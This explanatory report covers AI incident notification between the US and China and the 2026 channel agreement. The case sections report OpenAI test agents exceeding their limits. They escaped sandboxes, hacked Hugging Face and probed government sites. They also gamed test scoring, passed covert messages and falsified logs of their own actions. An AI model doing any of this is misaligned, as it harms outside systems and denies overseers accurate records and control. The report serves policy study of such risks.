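# Notification of AI accidents and incidents between rival states

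## What does it mean to notify a rival of an AI incident, and why would a state do it?

When a state notifies a rival of an AI incident, its government tells the other that an AI system from its own country has caused harm or come close to causing it. The two governments agree beforehand which kinds of events call for a message, who sends it and who receives it. States have made similar arrangements about encounters between warships and accidents at nuclear reactors. The practice is very new for AI. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* that the United States proposed a notification mechanism to China in September 2026 for AI incidents that could affect national security. A government that sends such a message has to admit a failure to a rival, which may be the country it least wants to know about it.

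### Incidents, hazards and near-misses

The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries to which the United States belongs and China does not, published a set of definitions in 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an *AI incident* as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

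- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An incident is *serious* if, for example, it kills someone or disrupts infrastructure gravely and irreversibly. It is a *disaster* if it disrupts a community or society so badly that it may test or exceed that society's capacity to cope.

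An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of those harms. Hazards include *near-misses*, which are events that could have led to harm but did not, either because somebody caught the problem or by luck. They also include flaws in a system's design or training that have not yet had any effect.

The OECD wrote these definitions to help countries record and compare harms, and they don't suit the needs of a rival government well. They are too broad, since training a model on copyrighted work or damage to a company's reputation can count as an incident, and no foreign ministry needs an urgent message about either. They also rank events by harm done. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise reserves the word "incident" for events with consequences such as injury or property loss. But a near-miss that hurt nobody may alarm a rival far more than an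 incident that disrupted a hospital's work for a day.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses *AI agent* to mean an AI that makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks, for instance by creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. A *test environment* is a computer system, isolated from the outside as far as its builders can manage, in which developers run a model to find out what it does. *Loss of control* occurs when an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it more strictly, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and records wide disagreement among experts about how likely that is.

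### Notification, hotline, public report and rule of conduct

Notification is one of what diplomats call *confidence-building measures*, agreed practices that lower the risk of war by misunderstanding without limiting arms. They became common during the Cold War. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) argues that no state has perfect information about what another can do or means to do, so habits that make behaviour predictable leave less room for misreading. The measures are often voluntary, and states can start small and change them more easily than a treaty, but they can also drop them more easily.

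Four things in or near this family are easy to confuse.

A *notification* is a message that one government sends another, under a prior arrangement, to report that a specified kind of event has happened. The event itself triggers the message, so sending it does not depend on anyone judging that there is a crisis or on a leader wanting to talk. An *incident channel* is the set of standing contact points and procedures through which governments exchange notifications and follow-up questions.

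A *hotline* lets leaders or defence chiefs speak to each other in a crisis. It has no rules about when to call or what to say, and it works only if somebody answers. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues collect several explanations that researchers offered at the time. One was that the Chinese military saw such measures as a disadvantage and as a way of normalising brazen behaviour. Another was that Chinese officers try above all to avoid being blamed for a mistake or having to report one to their superiors. A written notification does not require anyone to answer a phone, but officers may still be reluctant to report bad news, including in the state that has to send the notification.

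A *public report* goes to everyone. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draws on press coverage, and *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an event, seven of them mandatory. Companies also publish *system cards*, which describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results. A rival can read all this for free, but publishers choose when to release it and leave out whatever they want to protect. Outsiders also have trouble checking system cards, and Shoker and colleagues warn that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

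A company's confidential report to its own regulator is different from notification between states, but it matters here because a government cannot notify a rival of something that its own companies have not told it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that such reporting systems differ along seven dimensions, including who reports to whom, whether near-misses count and whether reporting is compulsory.

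A *rule of conduct* sets out what each side will or will not do, such as the peacetime "rules of the road" for navies that meet at sea. Two states would be making a rule of conduct if they agreed not to let AI agents probe each other's nuclear command networks. If one side's agent did so anyway, a message admitting it would be a notification. States can have either without the other, but a notification is easier to interpret when both sides already agree on what should not have happened.

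Shoker and colleagues report that participants in a workshop convened by OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, could not settle which behaviours or misuses of a model should qualify as an "incident" for sharing between parties. The participants did see a possible distinction between discovering that a model has a new and dangerous ability and people misusing a model on a large scale.

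### Three classes of event

To a rival government, the amount of harm matters less than whether it can see the event for itself and how it will interpret what it sees. By these two criteria, AI incidents and near-misses fall into three classes.

*Cross-border events* spill over into another country. Suppose a shipping company's AI agent for booking berths malfunctions and floods a foreign port's booking system until the cranes stop. The port's operators know at once that something is wrong, and their government can know within hours. The government of the shipping company's country may be the last to hear. Nobody at the port can see the cause, because the faulty agent is on someone else's computers. As far as they can tell, the flood of bookings could be the work of criminals or a foreign intelligence service.

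*Attack-like events* are those that a rival could mistake for a hostile act, even if they do no damage. For example, an army might set an AI agent to look for weak points in the army's own networks, but an error in its instructions might lead the agent to probe the computers behind a rival's air-defence radars. The rival's network defenders could see the probing but could not tell that nobody had ordered it. The army running the agent would have the records that show this, but its officers might not have noticed the probing yet.

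Even full records may not settle who or what was responsible. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Shoker and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected the error, but the crew acted on the first identification. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian but kept quiet, believing the machine was more likely to be right. Investigators had to separate human error from machine error with access to the crews and the data, while a rival watching from outside in the first hour has much less information.

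*Contained events* stay inside a laboratory. Suppose a company is testing a frontier model, and the model switches off the software that records its actions. An engineer notices an hour later and ends the test. The company's staff know what happened, and their government knows if the company tells it. A rival state can learn that anything happened only through spies, a leak or a later publication.

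These classes overlap. The misdirected army agent has also crossed a border, and an AI system that escapes a test environment turns a contained event into a cross-border one as soon as it reaches a computer abroad. Still, a notification adds something different to what the rival knows in each class. After a cross-border event, it explains the cause of damage the rival has already seen. After an attack-like event, it gives an account of intent, which the rival has good reason to doubt. After a contained event, the rival first learns from the notification that the event happened.

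### Why a state might consider attacking a rival's AI programme

Misunderstandings about AI matter more because states already have grounds to fear one another's programmes. Strategists are most concerned about fears that could lead to a *preventive attack*, which is an attack (including sabotage) meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger or more dangerous later.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state racing to build AI far more capable than any human threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the result. Losing control would endanger every other state, while keeping control could give it the means to dominate its rivals, for example by finding their nuclear submarines or building a missile defence that they cannot penetrate. Rivals therefore have a motive to disrupt the project before it succeeds, by covertly interfering with the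 training of models or physically attacking data centres. The paper holds that the leading AI powers already live under this mutual threat of sabotage. It cites nuclear precedents: Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

A state can have reason to notify a rival even if the danger the rival fears is not real. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI could give any country a lasting and decisive advantage over nuclear-armed rivals, because it would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a bearable level. But if a rival's leaders believe that it could, and that their country's survival is at stake, they may accept a risk of nuclear escalation to prevent it. Private companies build most frontier models in the United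 States, but this does little to reassure a rival. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts who discussed AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival that thinks this way will treat a company's accident as evidence about the state.

Uncertainty makes all of this worse. Missiles and aircraft can be counted, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI capability is hard to count and that assessments of it are often wrong. Two governments can look at the same programme and reach very different views of who is ahead. There is also some evidence to support the fear of losing control. To show that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the paper cites, among other evidence, reports on the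 July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. A RAND researcher adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to strike.

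These are good reasons to think open war over AI unlikely. They are weaker reasons to think covert sabotage unlikely, since it costs the attacker less and can be denied. They would also be weaker if one side's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Rendall and colleagues think leaders might then run nuclear risks, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. War between nuclear powers would be so destructive that even a small chance of it gives each side a selfish reason to calm the other. Patell and Guest likewise describe American restraint as a way to protect the United States rather than a favour to its adversaries.

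*Reassurance* here means making a rival think it less likely that a state intends to attack it or has lost control of something dangerous to it. A notification might do that. The army whose agent accidentally entered the radar network could report the intrusion before the rival's defenders drew their own conclusion, and a state that regularly disclosed its failures might seem less likely to be hiding a disaster.

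The rival might also learn from the notice that the sender has a model able to do what it describes, that the sender's safeguards failed, and how long the failure went unnoticed. Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to join security arrangements that require much openness about national capabilities. The argument of Hendrycks and colleagues adds a further reason for reluctance, because one honest notice could feed both of the fears they describe, that the sender's AI is becoming powerful and that the sender cannot control it. The central question is therefore whether reporting AI failures to a rival reassures the rival more than it exposes the sender.

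## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about who learns what, and when?

A government can notify a rival only of what it knows, and in the best-documented AI incident of 2026 even the company responsible was slow to find out. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither company learned that the agents were OpenAI's until a week after the break-in ended. The two companies and a group of outside investigators have since published enough to reconstruct who knew what on most of the important dates.

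### Warning signs from May to July

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the first signs to May. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried and failed to get around a block on internet access, which it needed to finish its task. Within days other agents were leaving each other messages on an internal service that OpenAI had not meant for that use. By 26 May some had reached the internet. Around that time an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission, so some employees knew of the behaviour about six weeks before the attack.

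Others at OpenAI learned more over the following weeks. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking skills. They saw that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic crashed the internal service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, repaired it and reported a flaw to the software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

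At this stage outsiders could see almost nothing. OpenAI's account of these weeks mentions no message to any government, and probably no one at the company could have written a useful one, because the people who had seen the separate signs had not connected them.

### The break-in and the search for its cause

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run from start to finish by AI agents and reported that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the agents, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run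 without restrictions. Both possibilities pointed to a human attacker rather than an accident at an American laboratory.

OpenAI learned of the attack from this announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. The investigation that identified the source of the attack began two days later, when agents' activity inside OpenAI's network set off another alert. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI discovered through this exchange that it was responsible. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

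Hugging Face accepted the explanation the same day, when its chief executive, Clement Delangue, wrote that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He had good grounds, since each company held half of the evidence and the same credentials and outside storage account appeared in both investigations. A government that admits an accident to a rival could offer similar details for the victim to check against its own records. Matching records would show where the attack came from, but they would be much weaker evidence of whether anyone had ordered it.

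### What the US government knew

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, so part of the US government knew about it by 16 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI understood its own role. At that point, the FBI could have known that AI agents had broken into an American company, but not whose agents they were.

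There is less evidence about the second and more important fact. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026) cites one anonymous person familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before its public announcement. If so, the administration knew at most about a day before the public, because OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that a White House official later confirmed that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had received a briefing. That supports the claim that a briefing took place but does not show when.

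There is no public sign that Washington passed any information to Beijing or any other government before 21 July. The White House has also left public disclosure largely to the companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House's new framework for advanced models contains no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that a model causes before release.

### What the August reports disclosed

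OpenAI's first announcement left out a great deal, including that the trouble had begun in May. The public learned this only on 5 August, when two OpenAI employees spoke at a security conference in Las Vegas (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*). The fullest accounts came out on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report, and the other was written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

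The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand unredacted records of what agents had done and written. Before their report, people believed that one or two agents had carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) put the number at about 700. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on 8 July. Roughly 1,200 of them found the message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files through it in less than a week. The 700 attackers came from this group.

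Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the tests. They looked for ways to trick the automatic scoring into passing them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in anyway because they expected it to help the group.

A foreign intelligence service could have learned a good deal about what American models can do from the two reports. OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. The model was about as large as OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol and was trained to persist and to work in groups. The agents went from a single foothold to control across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that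 a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

The reports are just as informative about OpenAI's weaknesses. Staff had seen the warnings and not acted on them, and agents had read 956 stored secrets inside the company's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some of these secrets were credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using forbidden methods. At least a fifth of the agents studied by the outside investigators showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. OpenAI stated that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests.

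OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. It promised to isolate its research computers more tightly, automatically monitor what models write as they reason, change its training and create a central process for handling incidents.

The investigators did not examine OpenAI's response or its repairs, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text except the general terms of the work. The investigators said they had marked any place where OpenAI removed something important to their conclusions. A rival government reading the two documents would therefore have independent evidence of what went wrong in July, but would have to rely on OpenAI's own claim that it could now prevent a repeat.

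### The September pause

Less than four weeks after that assurance, on 20 September, an agent in a training run again reached the public internet, where it used a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. The news was public by 26 September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades made after July were insufficient.

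OpenAI had clearly become faster at detection, since in July it took nine days from the first break-in to learn what its agents had done, but containment had failed again. The disclosure could therefore make a rival more confident that OpenAI would notice an escape but less confident that it could prevent one.

Another set of incidents, involving government computers, came out the same week. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one, agents found access keys for data at the Department of Education, although they collected only public information. In another, they took public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI warned the agencies.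 Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into the Department of Education's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

These events resembled attacks, and the target happened to be the company's own government. If the site had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its defenders would have seen an American company's agents trying to break in and might have waited weeks for an explanation.

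### Chinese reactions

Chinese readers had access to all of this. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* records that OpenAI and the outside investigators published Chinese translations of their August reports. The first wave of Chinese coverage, however, concentrated on how Hugging Face analysed the attack. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker using it. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, which it ran on its own computers.

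The state-run *Global Times* covered this on 23 July in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026). The article quoted Chinese experts who saw it as vindicating China's open approach to AI. One of them, Liu Dian of Fudan University, called for China and the US to work together on monitoring risks and responding to security problems. The article also quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, who objected to politicising technology. Lin was responding to an American accusation that the Chinese company Moonshot had copied one of Anthropic's models, and did not comment on OpenAI's accident.

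On 3 August the state magazine *Beijing Review* went further, crediting Chinese technology in *Who's watching the machines?* (2026) with having "neutralized" the incident. The evidence does not support that. Hugging Face's announcement describes GLM-5.2 as a tool for analysing the logs. A Hugging Face manager did tell CNBC that the model had helped the company contain the attack quickly. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both August reports closely, found no evidence that open models had provided any significant defence during the attack. Western reporters also overstated the model's part. A Reuters story, carried by Aaj TV as *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), said Hugging Face had used the model "to rein in" the agent.

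The same *Beijing Review* article made a point more relevant to notification: AI agents can cross borders in an instant, but the laws and emergency procedures needed to stop them are not connected. In the United States, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) also took the case as evidence that the two countries' security is linked, because a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American victim of the tool it needed.

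Coverage became more sober after the August reports came out. On 29 August *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, summarised them in neutral, technical terms without proposing policy. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, had argued in July that disclosures of AI incidents should separate confirmed facts from speculation and from claims that still lack evidence.

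A day after the ministry newspaper's article, a commentary channel of the state broadcaster CCTV published a long attack on Anthropic and American AI politics. It demanded a definition of safety threats that both sides could accept, rather than one declared by a single country or company. That objection could hinder any notification agreement, because Beijing might treat an American list of reportable events as another unilateral definition.

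This shows that a detailed admission can help both a rival's engineers and its propagandists, but it doesn't reveal what China's security agencies concluded.

### Kimi K3 and the shortage of Chinese cases

The nearest Chinese counterpart involved Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* reported that, according to the American research firm Frontier Security, the model had got out of a test environment. The incident only slightly resembled the Hugging Face attack, although some headlines made it sound like a repeat. Frontier was running the test, and The Next Web (2026) explained that a configuration error had left the environment open to the internet. The model went online and found the answers to its test, but it did not break into anyone's systems.

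The OECD's public incident monitor recorded no direct harm, so the event counts as a hazard rather than an incident in the OECD's terms. The monitor's machine-written summary, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (OECD, 2026), places the tests in the United Kingdom, apparently because the test environment used software from a British government institute. Someone who read only that entry could easily think a British laboratory had lost control of a Chinese model.

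Moonshot did not run the test, so we cannot judge its openness from its silence beforehand. The case does show how much a rival can learn about an open-weight model without being told. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the model themselves. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the latest frontier models at hacking. But testing a finished model does not reveal what happened inside Moonshot during training.

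No Chinese developer is known to have published an account of its own accident comparable to OpenAI's. Outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese developers have had no such accidents or have not reported them. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough yet to face the risks that worry American companies. The British and American test results lend his suggestion some support. Chinese companies may also look less hard for such behaviour, or find it and not report it. Thorbecke mentions a paper co-written by the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", so Chinese developers are at least aware of the problem.

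### How quickly the facts came out

| Event | Who knew first | When the public learned | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents going online without permission, May | A team at OpenAI, around 26 May | 5 August, about ten weeks later | OpenAI |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 16 July, three days after it ended | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's responsibility for the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face, 20 July | 21 July, the next day | OpenAI |
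| Agent reaching the internet, 20 September | OpenAI, within 15 minutes | By 26 September, within six days | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3 leaving a test environment | Frontier Security | 6 August | Frontier Security |

OpenAI disclosed incidents quickly when a victim had already made the damage public, but slowly when only its own staff had noticed them. The September case is a partial exception, because no outside victim had complained. But by then Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states had told it to preserve documents, so another long silence would have been risky. In the weeks after the July attack, Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

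Companies sometimes volunteer such information without a scandal to prompt them. In April, three months before the Hugging Face attack made the subject famous, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had escaped a test environment and emailed one of the company's researchers. This was an admission about both the model's ability and the company's safeguards.

### What the case implies for a private notice

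Even if the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September had existed in July, Washington could not have used it to explain the attack before 20 July, a week after the break-in ended and a day before the public knew. For an event like this one, between two American companies, a private notice would have given Beijing almost no information that it could not soon read in the news.

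The week of ignorance would have mattered much more if the agents had broken into a Chinese platform. From 13 July, its defenders would have been studying a sophisticated attack by AI agents without knowing who was behind it. If Beijing had asked Washington about it on 17 July, an honest American official would have denied knowing anything, then had to withdraw the denial within days. Chinese officials might reasonably have wondered whether the first answer was a lie. The channel could still have helped the two sides compare technical records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did when they solved the case. It would have worked better for asking questions than for sending finished explanations.

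An early notice would also have been wrong in important ways. If sent on 21 July, it might have described a single agent and a problem that began that month. By late August, the sender would have had to correct this to 700 agents and warning signs going back to May. A suspicious recipient could take such corrections as proof of an attempted cover-up unless the two sides had agreed from the start that first reports would be provisional.

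The case is much weaker evidence about how a rival would react. Nothing Chinese was damaged, so Beijing had no attack to explain and no immediate need for reassurance. State media articles are written for an audience, and officials who receive a confidential message may respond quite differently. And because Hugging Face had already gone public, OpenAI could not really say nothing, whereas a state can when an accident stays inside a laboratory.

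A company's admission also cannot settle every question that a government's could. OpenAI could explain that its agents had been trying to pass a test, but it could not promise on Washington's behalf that no American agency had been involved. A government that had just found foreign AI agents in its networks would want an answer on that point before almost anything else.

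## What have the United States and China agreed about AI incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for messages about AI incidents. Each government announced this in a single sentence, and neither has published any rules for using the channel. As announced, the agreement requires them to create the channel but doesn't require either to report anything. By early December there was no public sign that the channel was working. The agreement goes further than the two countries' talks in 2024, which dealt with the general risks of AI and with nuclear weapons but not with how to notify each other of an accident.

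### From Geneva to Beijing

Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to such talks at a summit in California six months earlier. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

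Biden and Xi themselves reached a more specific agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This set a rule of conduct, but it gave the two governments no way to check on each other and no procedure for notifying each other of a malfunction. The promise was also easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

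Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the first of their three meetings that year. They agreed there to create a Board of Trade, which chooses goods for mutual tariff cuts. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing guide for a dialogue held in July, described a growing gap between the two countries on AI. The two governments took up AI in September through their trade negotiators.

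### The proposal of 20 September

On Sunday 20 September, three days before Xi began a state visit to the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, during talks in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American export controls on AI chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Leaving out the export controls meant the negotiators could discuss accidents without first settling the dispute that had soured the Geneva talks.

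By coincidence, OpenAI's September escape happened on the same day, but the news came out only after the negotiators had gone home.

Chinese accounts of the Manhattan talks were vaguer than American ones. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. The announcement, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), did not mention incident alerts.

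### Two versions of one agreement

The White House published its list of the summit's results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), a day later, with AI as the seventh of eight items. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, used the same sentences about AI as the ministry. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese wording in full. The two versions differ in small but informative ways.

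| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Status of the channel | Agreed to establish it | Agree to establish it |

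"Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. The White House clearly intended the channel to cover incidents like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which the researchers' definition would exclude. It announced that the two sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). However, the Chinese government's English texts used "AI" the next day and were still using it in November.

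Officials can exchange messages even if they call the technology by different names. The mismatch matters more as a sign that the two governments did not issue a joint text. They issued separate summaries, which describe even the agreed vocabulary differently. If they later disagree about what they promised, they will have no shared wording to consult.

The White House described the dialogue as "established", while the Chinese version said that the two countries "agree on the establishment" of it. The Chinese wording was more accurate. On 10 November, more than six weeks after the White House description, Bessent spoke of the dialogue as something the two countries were still setting up, according to *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026). Both versions describe the channel as something that the governments would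 create later.

China's Foreign Ministry added, outside its eight numbered items, that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, noted that the Chinese statement gave few details. The statement does not explain how the military arrangement and the AI channel would fit together. If an army's AI agent strayed into a rival's air-defence network, officials would have to decide during the crisis which of the two channels to use.

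### What the two governments have not made public

A working notification system needs rules that both sides know in advance. On five basic points the public record is empty or nearly so.

- *Triggers.* Neither government has said which events call for a message. Sedensky reported that the September proposal covered incidents that could affect national security, the summit texts mention "incidents" without any qualification, and Bessent spoke in November of "serious" ones.
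- *Operators.* Nobody has publicly named the office that would send or receive messages on either side. The candidates include finance ministries, foreign ministries, technical agencies and the armed forces.
- *Deadlines.* EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported Bessent's view that either side should be able to send prompt warnings. "Prompt" could mean an hour or a week.
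- *Content.* Berkowitz found it unclear what kinds of notification the two sides would give each other. A message might contain only the fact that something had gone wrong, or it might include technical records that the recipient could check.
- *Confidentiality.* There is no public rule on whether a recipient may publish a message, or pass it to its intelligence agencies or its own AI companies.

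EconoTimes says that public statements do not explain what should happen after an alert, such as whether the recipient may ask questions and expect answers.

Some of these terms may exist but be unpublished. Governments often keep the operating details of crisis lines secret, and have good reason to hide contact procedures from hackers. But companies in the country sending a notification need to know at least which events trigger one, because they would have to supply the information.

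Without agreed definitions, it is unclear whether a notification channel would cover OpenAI's escape of 20 September 2026. The escape did no reported harm beyond the company, so under the OECD's definition it would be a hazard rather than an incident, and a channel limited to incidents would not cover it. A channel for anything that could affect national security might cover it, because the escape involved a frontier model. Washington could defend either choice under the summit texts, but Beijing could resent whichever one it made.

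It is also unclear which country would have to report an incident like the one involving Kimi K3. EconoTimes describes Bessent's idea as a warning from each side about incidents involving "its models". Moonshot built Kimi K3, but an American firm was running the test in which the model went online. If the developer's country must report, Beijing would have to report an event it had no way of knowing about. If the operator's country must report, Washington would have to warn China about a Chinese model. The same confusion could arise with any open-weight model.

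### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and described the channel as a direct way of "alerting each other to serious incidents". He also warned Americans to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

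These American expectations are more ambitious than the summit texts, which mention neither testing nor human control. If the two sides compared testing methods, their engineers would find each other's incident messages easier to understand. But Shi and Liu's report for Xinhua, China's state news agency, left out the exchange on testing and the channel, though it mentioned the dialogue and its aim of preventing misunderstandings.

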